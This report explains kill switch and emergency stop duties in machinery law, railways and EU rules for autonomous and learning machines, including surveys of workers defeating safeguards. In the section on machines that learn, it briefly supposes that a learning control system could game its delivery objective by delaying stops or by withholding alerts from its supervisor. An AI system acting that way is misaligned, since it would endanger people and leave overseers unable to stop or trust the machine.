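# Kill switches and emergency stop mandates in machinery, process plants, trading and vehicles, and what transfers to AI

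## What a legal duty to be able to stop a machine consists of

A kill switch is a control that halts a machine or process at once, whatever it is doing. The name is informal. The usual term in factory law is emergency stop, reactor engineers talk of trips, and EU trading rules use the term kill functionality. The law can require whoever builds or runs a dangerous system to be able to stop it, and sometimes to actually do so. In some places, this kind of duty is more than a century old. This report covers how such duties work in factories, process plants, reactors, markets and vehicles, how well they have worked, and how much of them could apply to AI systems.

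### A conveyor, part by part

If a worker slips and lands on a sawmill conveyor that carries logs into a chipper, a series of parts has to work for the belt to stop in time. This series is called the stop function. It runs from the signal that something is wrong to the device that acts on it, and the red button most people picture is one part of it.

The chain begins with a trigger, the sign of danger. Here it is the sight of a man on the belt, but it could also be a reading, such as a motor current that climbs because something has jammed the rollers. An emergency stop is a stop that a person starts with a single deliberate action to avert a present or imminent danger. A trip is a stop that starts automatically when a measured value crosses a set limit.

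Someone or something must then decide to stop the machine. In an emergency stop, a person decides on the spot, perhaps in half a second. In a trip, an engineer made the decision months or years earlier by choosing the limit, and a relay carries it out. The person best placed to decide may also be the one in danger. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 296-806-42004*, a rule on conveyors, covers the sawmill case. It accepts, among other arrangements, an operator who cannot fall onto the belt, has a full view of the point where material enters, and keeps the stop under continuous control.

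A stop command needs a channel to the machine, which on a conveyor is a pull cord or a few metres of wire. Washington requires the stopping device to control the conveyor directly, to work without other equipment having to stop first, and to be impossible to override from another location. Each requirement removes a way for the command to be lost or countermanded before it reaches the motor.

The device that carries out a stop removes either energy or permission to act. Usually it removes energy, as when a contactor (a heavy electrical switch) opens and cuts the motor's supply. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which governs the design of machines sold in the Union, normally requires the supply to the actuators (the parts that make things move) to be off once the machine has stopped. The regulation also allows an "operational stop", in which the actuators keep their supply but lose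 permission to move, and it requires the stop condition to be monitored for as long as it lasts. Withdrawing permission is easier to reverse than cutting the supply, but it is weaker because it depends on a control system that is still working properly. In trading, a stop can only withdraw permission, because an order has no motor to disconnect.

A stopped belt is usually in a safe state, a condition in which people can leave the system without it causing harm. But a loaded belt on a slope may run backwards once the motor stops holding it, and a magnet crane drops its load if it loses current. The EU regulation therefore requires that a power failure not make any moving part, or anything the machine is holding, fall or fly out. It also allows some circuits to stay connected after isolation, for example to hold parts in place.

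In a fail-safe design, loss of power, signal or a component leads to the safe state. The American rule for conveyors that load and unload ships, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Powered conveyors*, requires electrically released brakes to stay on until power arrives and to engage automatically if it fails. A cut cable or a blown fuse therefore leaves the brake holding the belt. A brake that needed current to clamp would work in normal operation but fail if its cable were cut.

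The last part of the duty is a rule for restarting. A latching stop device holds the stop command until someone deliberately releases it, so the system cannot restart by itself. Without latching, a conveyor belt could start moving again when the person pressing the button let go, even with someone still on it. The US construction rule on conveyors, as published by FindLaw, requires that the conveyor be unable to start until someone has reset the switch that stopped it. A conveyor manufacturer's manual on manualedistruzioni.it also requires an inspection to find the cause before the reset or restart, which must happen where the stop began, so that whoever resets the switch has to go there and will presumably see anyone still on the belt.

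Releasing a latch should allow a restart but not trigger one. The EU regulation requires a separate voluntary act to restart a machine after any stoppage, whatever the cause, though machinery in automatic mode may restart on its own if that creates no hazard. A machine also must not start unexpectedly when electricity returns after a power cut.

### Two errors

A stop can fail to happen when someone needs it, or happen when there is no danger. An automatic stop of the second kind is called a spurious trip. With given equipment, reducing one error generally increases the other. If the conveyor's relay trips at 110% of the normal motor current, a load of wet logs may stop the line several times a shift. If it trips at 200%, the belt may drag a trapped arm some distance before the current is high enough to trip the relay. Better sensors can reduce both errors at extra cost, but someone still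 has to choose the threshold.

Guards around stop buttons involve the same trade-off. Employers install them because people bump into the buttons, but a guard that blocks an elbow can also slow a hand. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, has cited employers for such guards, according to the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2025). A ring-shaped guard is generally acceptable only if it leaves a clear area 120 mm across, centred on the button, with nothing in that area higher than the button when pressed. Someone must be able to hit the button with a palm without aiming, even if accidental presses sometimes stop the line for a few minutes.

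That preference makes sense on a conveyor because an unnecessary stop there causes little disruption. But the UK Parliament's *Factories Act 1937* made an allowance for continuous processes in which stopping a shaft would "seriously interfere" with the work. Under ministerial regulations, certain men over eighteen could oil moving shafts or shift belts on them, and an unfenced part could be judged safe enough without regard to these men. Parliament therefore accepted some risk to them to avoid stopping the process.

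False stops also weaken the protection. Small motorboats often have a kill cord, a lanyard that cuts the engine if the person steering goes overboard. Some users find it a nuisance and clip it to the boat instead of to themselves, so the engine keeps running if they fall out. Engineers in the process industries measure the risk of a missed stop as the probability of failure on demand, and the rules for chemical plants are largely based on that measure.

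### The dead-man's handle

Railways introduced a stop that requires no decision in an emergency. The Interborough Rapid Transit Company, which opened New York's first subway in 1904, described the device in a book it published that year, now on Project Gutenberg. The motorman had to keep his hand on the controller while the train moved. If he let go, the power went off and the brakes came on. The company called this a recent invention and said its trains were the first to use it in practical service. *The New York Subway Instruction Car* (Scientific American, 1904) reported that trying to reverse the motors while the train was running had the same effect. It also reported that the brake was "automatically tripped" if a motorman missed or ignored a stop signal, which is an early use of "tripped" in roughly its present sense.

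An emergency stop works only if someone activates it, but the train stops whenever the driver lets go of the handle, just as the conveyor brake engages when it loses electric current. The EU regulation applies the same principle to portable tools, which must present no risk of running on after the operator has let go of the handles.

Stopping a train in a tunnel raises the question of what counts as safe there, and the Interborough engineers had thought about it. Every ticket booth had a glass-fronted box with a hook inside. Pulling the hook opened the circuit breakers that fed the power rail in that section and rang gongs in the substations and the dispatchers' offices. The tunnel lights ran from separate generators, so passengers in a stranded train would not also be in the dark. For the case that this lighting failed, the company hung a few lamps by the stairs and platform edges on the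 power rail's own circuit. One fault could hardly take out both. (A single fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards is called a common-cause failure, and it does a good deal of damage in later regimes.)

The handle responds only to pressure, though, which doesn't prove that the driver is conscious. In 2003, a train driver had a sudden cardiac arrest at Waterfall, south of Sydney. His train had a pedal instead of a handle, and the emergency brake never came on. The commission of inquiry, as summarised by Research Data Australia, found that the weight of his legs was enough to hold the pedal in position after he collapsed.

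In Manchester, a tram ran past its platform and a stop signal at Deansgate-Castlefield after the driver temporarily lost awareness without collapsing. The trams avoided a collision only because the driver of a second tram saw the first one coming and stopped. Britain's rail accident investigators concluded in RAIB's *Report 06/2020* (2020) that the safety device, which was not broken, had missed the lapse because it was not designed to detect it. Writing for the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, Stewart (2020) noted more generally that devices relying on force at the controls do not necessarily detect an inattentive driver.

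The usual remedy on trains is a vigilance device, which sounds a buzzer at intervals and brakes if the driver does not respond. It stops the train if the driver has slumped, but it also occasionally makes an emergency stop when an alert driver misses the buzzer. Well over a century after the New York handle, the regulator, ORR, reported that every British tram network had either fitted equipment to control speed and detect driver vigilance or supplied a plan with dates for doing so.

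### From the speaking tube to the cut-off

Factory law began with the channel between the worker and the engine. A steam-powered mill typically ran on one engine, whose power was carried through the building by shafts, pulleys and belts (transmission machinery). A worker caught by a belt on the third floor could not reach the engine. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 124*, still in force, requires a link between each room of steam-driven machinery and the engineer's room, by speaking tube, electric bell or "appliances to control the motive power", where an inspector thinks it necessary. The subject had reached the state's legislators by 1886, the year of the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *1886 House Bill 0266*. A speaking tube carries only a request, so stopping the engine depends on someone shouting and on the engineer hearing the request, believing it and acting.

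The French *Décret du 10 juillet 1913* (Journal Officiel, 1913) required both kinds of channel. An engine's stopping gear had to be within its driver's reach and outside the danger zone. Foremen and machine operators had to have within reach a means of asking for the engine to be stopped. Each operator also had to be able to disconnect his own machine from the drive without anyone's consent. An inspector who found an engine without a proper stop had to give the employer at least a month to fix it.

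Britain's 1937 Act went further by requiring every room where people worked to have "efficient devices or appliances" by which the power could "promptly be cut off" from the transmission machinery there. The *Factories Act 1961* repeated the duty word for word.

### Being able to stop, having to stop, being told to stop

The 1937 Act required cut-off devices to be "provided and maintained". Two subsections later, it required the gear for moving driving belts between pulleys to be "provided and maintained and used". The cut-off subsection therefore created a duty to have a capability but no duty to use it. An employer who installed a good cut-off, kept it in order and then failed to use it while a shaft drew somebody in would have complied with that subsection, even if he had broken other laws.

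A duty to have a working stop is easier to enforce than a duty to use it. An inspector can check that the stop works without waiting for an emergency, by pulling the lever. A duty to use it requires someone to specify when, and after an accident someone has to prove that the moment had come and that the operator knew it or should have known. This is probably one reason so many stop mandates are rules about equipment.

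An authority's power to order a stop is also separate. The 1937 Act let the minister require, for a whole class of machines, a device that "stops a machine forthwith in case of danger", but the section gave him no say over when anyone used it. An authority that can order a stop needs its own information about the danger and its own way of reaching whoever can stop the machine. A law can create any of these duties and powers without the others. For example, a rule may require a firm to be able to stop without specifying when it must, and a regulator may have the power to halt a service that its operator has no quick way to stop.

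The following sections cover emergency stop buttons in machinery law, remote stopping of autonomous mobile machinery under the EU regulation, automatic shutdown in chemical, oil and gas plants, and reactor trips. They then cover the kill functionality that EU rules require of algorithmic traders, circuit breakers that halt a whole market, remote supervision of driverless vehicles in Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan, and robotaxis in the United States. The same questions apply to each regime: what triggers the stop, who or what carries it out, what state the system ends in, who may restart it, whether the law requires having the capability, using it or obeying an order, and what happened when the stop was needed.

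## The emergency stop button in machinery law

Section 1.2.4 of Annex III to the EU Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets out the European rules for stopping a machine in about a page. The Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 did not change that date. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) still gives it in an account of the "Digital Omnibus" on AI, which came into force on 27 July. CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), an industry appeal made in January, concerned only the cybersecurity rules.

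The Regulation changes little for stop buttons. Its wording on stopping is almost identical to the Directive's, so most machines on sale already follow it. The legal form is different. As Murphy explains in *Machine head* (2026), a regulation applies directly in every member state, whereas each state had to write the Directive into its own law.

Both texts bind the people who make and sell machines, so section 1.2.4 requires a working stop but does not require anyone to use it, as with the cut-off rule in Britain's 1937 Act. Member states can still write their own rules to protect workers who use machines.

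### What Annex III requires

Every machine needs a normal stop control that brings it safely to a complete standstill. Each workstation also needs a control that stops some or all of the machine's functions, depending on the hazards there. Stop controls take priority over start controls, so if one worker presses start while another presses stop, the machine stays still. Once the machine has stopped, the power to its moving parts goes off, except in the monitored operational stop described earlier. That exception suits, for example, a packaging machine that pauses for a few seconds between batches.

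The emergency stop is in addition to these, for "actual or impending danger". It must be easy to identify, easy to see and quick to reach. A guidance note from the European Commission (2015) explains that it must be quick to reach because an emergency can call for split-second reactions, and that where to put the devices depends on factors such as the machine's size, the number of operators and the location of the danger zones. Ordinary controls have to be outside the danger zone, but an emergency stop may be inside it, since the person who needs it may be there. Where a machine has several control positions, using one normally locks out the others, except for their stop controls and emergency stops.

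The emergency stop must also work in every operating mode. A machine may have separate modes for production, setting up and cleaning. The mode an operator selects overrides all the others, but it must not override the emergency stop. Without this rule, a designer could disable the button in setting-up mode, when people work closest to the moving parts.

The button latches when pressed, and releasing it allows the machine to be restarted but does not restart it. The Regulation also requires that the button cannot latch without triggering a stop command. A button that could do so would be worse than no button, because someone might see it down and reach into a live machine.

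Portable hand-held and hand-guided machines are exempt, since the operator can usually let go. Machines are also exempt if an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures the risk requires. For example, an emergency stop would not make a small machine safer if the ordinary stop button is within easy reach and already stops the machine as fast as its mechanics allow.

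The stop controls on linked machines must also be able to stop related equipment if it would be dangerous for that equipment to keep running. If someone stops a machine that stacks crates but the conveyor feeding it keeps running, the crates pile up and fall.

The Regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible" but "without creating additional risks", and these two requirements can conflict. Sometimes stopping is not enough. A hand caught between two rollers stays trapped after they stop, so the device must also, where necessary, trigger or permit safeguard movements, such as the rollers moving apart.

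### Cutting the power or braking first

IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard for machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Europe uses CENELEC's version, *EN 60204-1* (2018), which is based on the 2016 international text.

| Stop category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the actuators goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The drives bring the machine to a halt under power, then the power goes off | Yes |
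| 2 | The drives bring the machine to a halt and the power stays on | No |

Category 2 is the electrical counterpart of the operational stop. The glossary entry *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor, limits it to changes of operating mode and rules it out when there is danger. A category 2 stop relies on the control system to hold the machine still, and that system may have caused the emergency.

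Category 0 has the safety advantage of relying on no software and no working drive, but it leaves the motor without the current it needs to brake. A heavy lathe chuck might coast for half a minute without power, while a powered motor could stop it in a few seconds. A robot arm's joints may stop at slightly different times when their brakes catch them separately, so the arm can swing off its programmed path and hit something. Some grinding machines hold the workpiece with a magnetic chuck, which releases it when the current is cut, as a magnet crane does with its load. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current edition of the emergency stop standard ISO 13850, notes that brakes and magnetic chucks may have to keep running through an emergency stop.

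According to its *Product manual*, ABB's IRC5 industrial robot controller removes power from the drive units immediately in a category 0 stop. In a category 1 stop, it uses the servo motors to stop the robot and removes the power after about one second.

That delay is a risk when the drive itself is faulty. The drive may fail to respond to the brake command, and an arm moving at 1.5 m/s could then travel another metre and a half before the power is cut. So neither category is always better. The earlier edition of the same standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), left the choice between categories 0 and 1 to each machine's risk assessment.

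### The red button

The red button comes from ISO 13850, not the Regulation. European machinery law sets the required results and leaves most of the engineering to standards. A manufacturer who follows a standard that the Commission has officially referenced is presumed to have met the matching legal requirement.

The 2006 edition described the device in detail, and the current edition keeps the main features. The part people operate is red, on a yellow background as far as practicable. It may be a mushroom-shaped button, a wire, a rope, a bar or a handle, and in some applications a foot pedal without a cover. Each operator's control station has one unless the risk assessment shows that the station doesn't need it.

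An emergency stop button uses direct opening action, which means that pressing it forces the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, without relying on a spring. If the contacts have welded together, which can happen after years of switching current, the force of the hand pulls them apart. If part of the device fails, sending the stop command must take priority over holding it, because a button that fails to stop the machine is more dangerous than one that fails to latch. These buttons have their own standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), which came out in a new edition that February.

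The rest of the circuit has to be reliable too. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions from performance level a to e according to how often they may fail dangerously. ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to meet at least level c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, or less than one in about 38 years of continuous running. The equivalent minimum on the safety integrity level (SIL) scale used in process plants is SIL 1, the lowest level. This is a fairly modest requirement, in keeping with the button's role as a backup.

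ISO 13850 requires the designer to arrange the emergency stop function so that deciding to press the button "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". A worker who has to wonder whether a stop will ruin a batch, drop a load or trap a colleague loses time and may decide not to press it. The designer must therefore consider these effects in advance.

The rule was meant to spare people choices, which is hard to do in large installations. By default, each button covers the whole machine, an area that ISO calls its span of control. But the standard allows several spans where stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Designers then have to make each span identifiable at the button, preferably with a pictogram or by the button's position, so that nobody has to read instructions first. They also have to consider what a person at the button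 can see, hear and smell. Even so, a worker in front of two red buttons with different spans has to choose between them.

An emergency stop button that does nothing when pressed is another hazard. Robot programmers carry a portable control panel with an emergency stop on it, and someone may unplug the panel and leave it on a bench. The 2006 edition called for care to avoid confusing active and inactive devices of this kind.

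ISO opened a periodic review of the 2015 edition on 15 October 2025 to decide whether to keep the standard as it is, revise it or withdraw it.

### Three and a half metres

Suppose a robot arm is moving at 1.5 m/s towards a worker who has stepped into its path. A colleague needs 2 seconds to notice and press the emergency stop, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to halt once the command arrives. At full speed throughout, the arm would travel

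1.5 m/s × (2 s + 0.3 s) = 3.45 m.

The arm slows down during the last 0.3 seconds, so the true distance is closer to 3.2 m if the braking is even. Either way, the arm will probably have reached the worker. Better brakes hardly help, because the colleague's reaction takes up 2 of the 2.3 seconds. Halving the stopping time saves at most about 20 cm. The 2-second reaction time is an assumption. Someone already watching with a hand over the button might need half a second, and someone facing the other way won't press it at all.

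A light curtain removes the colleague from the chain. It is a row of light beams across the opening to the danger zone, and anything that breaks a beam triggers a stop. The standard ISO 13855 lays down how far from the hazard the curtain must be. In the form engineers have used for years, the minimum distance is

S = K × T + C,

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from the breaking of the beam to standstill, and C allows for how far a hand can reach through before it breaks a beam. For distances above half a metre, K is 1,600 mm/s, roughly a brisk walk. For a curtain that detects objects of d millimetres, up to 40 mm, C is 8 × (d − 14) mm. If the curtain itself takes 0.02 seconds to respond and detects anything 30 mm thick, then for this robot

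S = 1,600 × 0.32 + 8 × (30 − 14) = 640 mm.

So 64 cm is enough. IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for safeguards* reports that ISO has since revised the standard, adding allowances that can increase the distance somewhat. The formula leaves out the arm's speed because the arm should have stopped by the time the person reaches it.

For the button, the same formula gives 1,600 × 2.3, or about 3.7 m. The colleague would have to start reacting while the worker was still that far from the hazard, every time, whereas a fixed fence doesn't depend on anyone reacting.

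This is why the European Union requires emergency stops to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". A manufacturer should first design out hazards, then put guards or protective devices around those that remain. Fixed guards can be removed only with tools. A guard that people need to open frequently has an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when the guard opens and prevents it from starting until the guard closes. If someone could reach the hazard before the machine stops, the guard must also stay locked until the danger is over.

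Machines with automatic safeguards still need an emergency stop button, because it lets a person respond to a danger that the designer missed, which no preset limit can do. A light curtain does not stop a broken tool from flying out, and someone already standing inside it may no longer be breaking a beam. Nobody designs a sensor for a scarf caught in a shaft on the one side of the machine that seemed harmless.

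The emergency stop is not meant to protect someone who climbs into the machine to repair it. ISO states that it does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up, since somebody else can release the button. For repairs, the Regulation requires separate isolators that disconnect the machine from its energy sources and can be locked off where reconnection could endanger people.

American rules follow much the same order but are more scattered. OSHA's general rule on machinery requires guarding but has no general requirement for an emergency stop. Its rules for particular machines, such as the conveyors already described, include stop controls. For mechanical power presses, OSHA requires a red stop control that overrides every other control, and sets the distance for light curtains at 63 inches per second multiplied by the stopping time. That speed, 1.6 m/s, is the walking speed used in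 ISO 13855. Under OSHA's rule on locking machines off before maintenance, push buttons do not count as devices that isolate a machine. The same stop categories appear in NFPA 79, the American electrical standard for industrial machinery, and in EN 60204, according to *Understanding the Stop and EN954-Safety Categories / Generating an Emergency Stop* by the drive maker Lenze.

### When people defeat the guards

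Ranking guards above buttons makes sense only if the guards stay in place and keep working. In *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study for Germany's statutory accident insurers, Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) investigated how often people disable them. They defined manipulation as disabling a protective device, with the result that people used the machine in a way its designer had not intended or without the necessary protection.

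The first part of the study was a short questionnaire, which drew 940 replies from people who worked in metalworking firms or supervised them. About 65% of the replies came from inspectors and company safety specialists. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of protective devices on machines had been bypassed, permanently or temporarily. The company specialists estimated just under a third. Respondents also attributed nearly a quarter of all work accidents to tampering. These figures are guesses by experienced people, because nobody counted the devices and the official accident statistics did not record tampering.

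For the second part, inspectors filled in a long questionnaire in the workshop whenever they found a defeated device or an employee pointed one out, and they collected 202 of these. Since every machine in the sample had a defeated device, the sample can't be used to estimate how common the practice is, but it gives a good picture of how and why people do it. Old equipment doesn't explain it, since 58% of the machines dated from 1995 or later and about half carried the CE mark, which declares conformity with European law. Most cases involved interlock switches. People bridged them, removed them, or plugged in a loose copy of the metal tongue that normally sits on the guard, so that the machine behaved as if the guard were shut. Defeating a device took 12 minutes on average. In more than two thirds of the cases where someone had defeated a device for a particular task, they left it defeated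 for automatic running.

Accidents (27) or near accidents (13) had happened on about a fifth of these machines, though the researchers could not attribute all of them to the tampering. On a scale from 1 to 6, inspectors rated the danger at 4.23 on average and operators at 2.53. More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe at the machine.

The study does not really support blaming the operators. When asked what the tampering was good for, about a quarter of operators named faster work and about as many named a better view of the process. In some 30 to 40% of the cases where people had tampered to run the machine automatically or set it up, the machine offered no safe way to do the job. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to bypass the device, and in ten the manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code. Nearly 60% of the firms tolerated the tampering.

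A newer survey, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, is broader but weaker because its respondents were self-selected. The insurers' research institute collected 839 replies between 2020 and 2022 through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. Respondents estimated that safeguards were out of action on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks, and 57.3% thought that defeating safeguards had become less common over ten years.

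The fall from 37% to 27% is weak evidence for them because the older figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking, while the newer one is a share of machines in all industries. (The insurers' English press summary of the 2006 report, on the DGUV site, incorrectly gives the 37% as a share of machines.) In wood and metal firms, the nearest match, the newer estimate is 39.6%. A machine usually has several safeguards and is counted if even one is out of action, so this figure is still compatible with some improvement. The two surveys show that the practice is common, but not whether it has become less so. The insurers elsewhere still describe the 2006 study as the only systematic one.

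EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) cites an estimate that defeated safeguards cause about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany, some of them fatal. The estimate appears to rest on experts attributing just over a quarter of machine accidents to defeated safeguards, so it is no more reliable than the survey answers.

None of this measures emergency stops directly. But on a machine with a bridged interlock, the emergency stop, meant as a backup, may be the only protection left, and the figure of three and a half metres for the arm applies again. Machinery law handles this partly by requiring guards that are "not easy to by-pass", though people with a screwdriver and twelve minutes may still try to bypass them.

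Removing the reason to tamper looks more promising. In the newer survey, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding as a task for which people commonly defeat safeguards, and 52.1% named setting up. For such work, the European Union allows a special mode in which the machine may run with the guard open. This mode must shut out all other modes, let dangerous parts move only while the operator holds a control, reduce the risk (for example, by slowing the machine), and prevent anyone from setting the machine off by touching a sensor. An operator who can safely watch the tool this way has less need to bridge the switch.

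Respondents from firms whose managers tolerated tampering with safeguards estimated that safeguards were disabled on 33% of machines, against 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV also found accidents from defeated safeguards about twice as common in those firms, at 36.8% against 17.9%. Small firms are both more tolerant of tampering and more prone to it, so part of that gap may come from size. Only 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeated light barriers and similar devices, compared with 45.4% for movable guards. The survey attributes this difference to light barriers and similar devices getting in the way less.

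## Remote stopping of autonomous and learning machines in the EU Machinery Regulation

An emergency stop button is of little use when nobody is near the machine. When a robot carries pallets through a warehouse at night or weeds a field, the nearest person may be in an office a kilometre away. The 2006 Directive had no rules for this case, because it was written for machines with a driver who rode on them, walked with them or steered them by remote control. The Machinery Regulation adds rules for machines without a driver and for control systems that change their own behaviour as they learn. There is no accident record under these rules yet, because they apply only from 20 January 2027.

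The European Union defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions, within its own travel and working area, without constant involvement from an operator. Road vehicles and farm tractors have their own EU laws, so the Regulation doesn't cover a self-driving tractor, but it does cover a machine mounted on one, as well as a weeding robot that doesn't count as a tractor.

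### What a remote supervisor may do

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III requires these machines to have, "where relevant", a supervisory function, which is a remote link that lets a human supervisor receive information and alerts and give a few orders. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, so one person could look after several machines.

The supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The remote link must not let the supervisor do anything else, such as steer the machine through its work or switch off its obstacle detection.

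The link may accept these orders only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or indirectly (through a camera, for example), and when the protective devices are working. This condition makes sense for starting and moving the machine, but the text also applies it to stopping, so on a literal reading a supervisor whose camera has failed could not stop the robot. In most such cases the robot should already be stationary, because its moving parts must stop without any order if part of a protective device fails, and the machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

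The ban on operating unless the supervisory function is active resembles the dead-man's handle, since the machine can run only as long as a condition continues to be met. It has a similar weakness because the Regulation does not define "active". A supervisor who has logged in and fallen asleep may well meet the requirement, much as the weight of the driver's legs held the pedal in position at Waterfall.

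Under section 3.3, the machine must perform its safety functions itself, even when it receives a remote order. If the supervisor tells a robot to back into a parking bay and someone is standing there, the robot must still stop. The supervisor can therefore order additional stops but cannot override the machine's own safety stops. The main protection is local, since the machine must work inside an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

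Section 3.3 also requires that each remote control unit clearly identify the machine it controls and that the machine respond only to the units meant for it. Otherwise, someone in a hall with forty identical robots could stop the wrong one.

### A robot that loses its radio link

Section 3.3.3 requires remotely driven machines to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, a stop signal arrives, the system detects a fault in a safety-related part, or no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The control unit sends this validation signal repeatedly to confirm that the link works.

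Suppose a warehouse robot under remote control is moving at 2 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s². Its designer has set the time limit at 0.5 seconds. If the link fails just after a valid signal, the robot travels

2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 2) = 2 m

before it comes to rest, half of it before the brakes come on. With a limit of 2 seconds it would travel 5 m. With 0.1 seconds it would travel only 1.2 m, but a brief loss of signal behind a steel rack would then stop it too. The Regulation gives no figure, so the manufacturer has to weigh distance against spurious trips.

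Now suppose the same robot is driving itself when the radio link fails. Its scanner and brakes don't need the radio, so it can still stop for someone who steps in front of it. But the supervisor can no longer see the camera picture, receive alerts or give orders. On the natural reading, the supervisory function is no longer active, so the robot must stop operating. However, the rule on validation signals, which sets a time limit, covers only remote-controlled machines. Section 1.2.6 also requires that the failure not prevent the robot from carrying out a stop command it has already received, and that the robot not drop its pallet.

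The robot may stop in front of a fire exit, and the supervisor cannot move it because the link is down. A designer could program it to drive to the nearest bay first. That would fit the requirement that a lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation, but it is hard to reconcile with the ban on operating without the supervisory function. A farm robot that loses its link halfway across a track raises the same problem. The European Commission's non-binding guide to the Regulation may clarify whether such movement is allowed. However, IBF Solutions' article *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated in November 2026, reports that the drafters are still finalising the explanations on autonomous mobile machines.

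When the link comes back, the robot must not start unexpectedly. Its travelling function does not need a latch, because section 3.3.3 exempts it from the general rules on stopping, including those on emergency stops, probably because a moving vehicle needs brakes more than it needs its power cut. Self-propelled machines must instead be able to slow down, stop and stay stopped at every load, speed and gradient the manufacturer allows. The general rules still cover the tools, such as the cutter on a mowing robot. Machines in automatic mode may restart without human action if this creates no hazard, so it is up to the designer to show whether a robot can safely resume its round by itself. A cautious designer would make it wait until the supervisor has looked at the camera picture and pressed start.

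### Machines that learn

Under Section 1.2.1, control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. Under these rules, a delivery robot that learns from experience may find a quicker route within its area, but it may not cut through a packing area outside it or shorten its safety distance by slowing down later when people are near.

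The section also requires that nothing prevent the machine from stopping once the stop command has been given. This rule applies to every control system, but it matters more for systems that learn. A system trained to complete as many deliveries as possible could score better by delaying its stops, and the manufacturer has to make that impossible. The rule covers only commands already given, and a system could also avoid stops by failing to alert the supervisor. The relevant protection in that case is section 3.2.4, which requires the supervisor's information to give a "complete and accurate view" of the machine.

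The control system must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and this data must be kept for a year. A separate log of interventions and safety software versions must run for five years. Both records may be used only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, and this section gives injured workers no access to them.

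It is less clear which machines these rules cover. The Regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". The term also affects who checks the machine, because a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to test products, must assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches". Industry representatives cited by IBF Solutions say nobody has finally settled what the wording means. One doubtful case is a camera system that learned to recognise people in the factory and has not changed since.

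### Tampering with the software

An intruder could use a supervisor's remote link to start a robot. Section 1.1.9, on "protection against corruption", therefore requires that connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that compliance depends on and protect them against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard.

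In a joint request published by CECIMO, the European machine tool association, industry groups asked for section 1.1.9 and the five-year log to be delayed until 11 December 2027. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, takes effect on that date. The groups estimated that compliance would cost more than €1 million per platform architecture, the common design behind a range of machines. Of the €1.33 million they itemised, €1.2 million pays six full-time staff for two years, so the estimate depends mainly on whether a firm needs that many people. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that buyers would later find it almost impossible to tell which machines had the protection. The European Commission foresaw no delay, according to its draft minutes of an April meeting, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

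### The carve-out from the AI Act

A robot whose safety depends on AI would have come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, changed that by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly to products in Section A, while for those in Section B the requirements come through the product's own law.

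The requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will therefore appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to Annex III by delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted in a law and which the Parliament or the Council can block. The act must apply by 2 August 2028 and give protection consistent with the AI Act. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, the duties that the act must reflect include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents and human oversight. The AI Act's article on human oversight provides for the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

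Industry's main argument was that firms had to go through overlapping assessments. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology industry's trade association, welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in the first year. More than 50 associations had signed a letter asking for the move. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reported that the German government also pushed hard to limit the AI Act's reach into industry. However, the AI Act already let firms build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management, as the Omnibus acknowledges in its preamble, which weakens the duplication argument.

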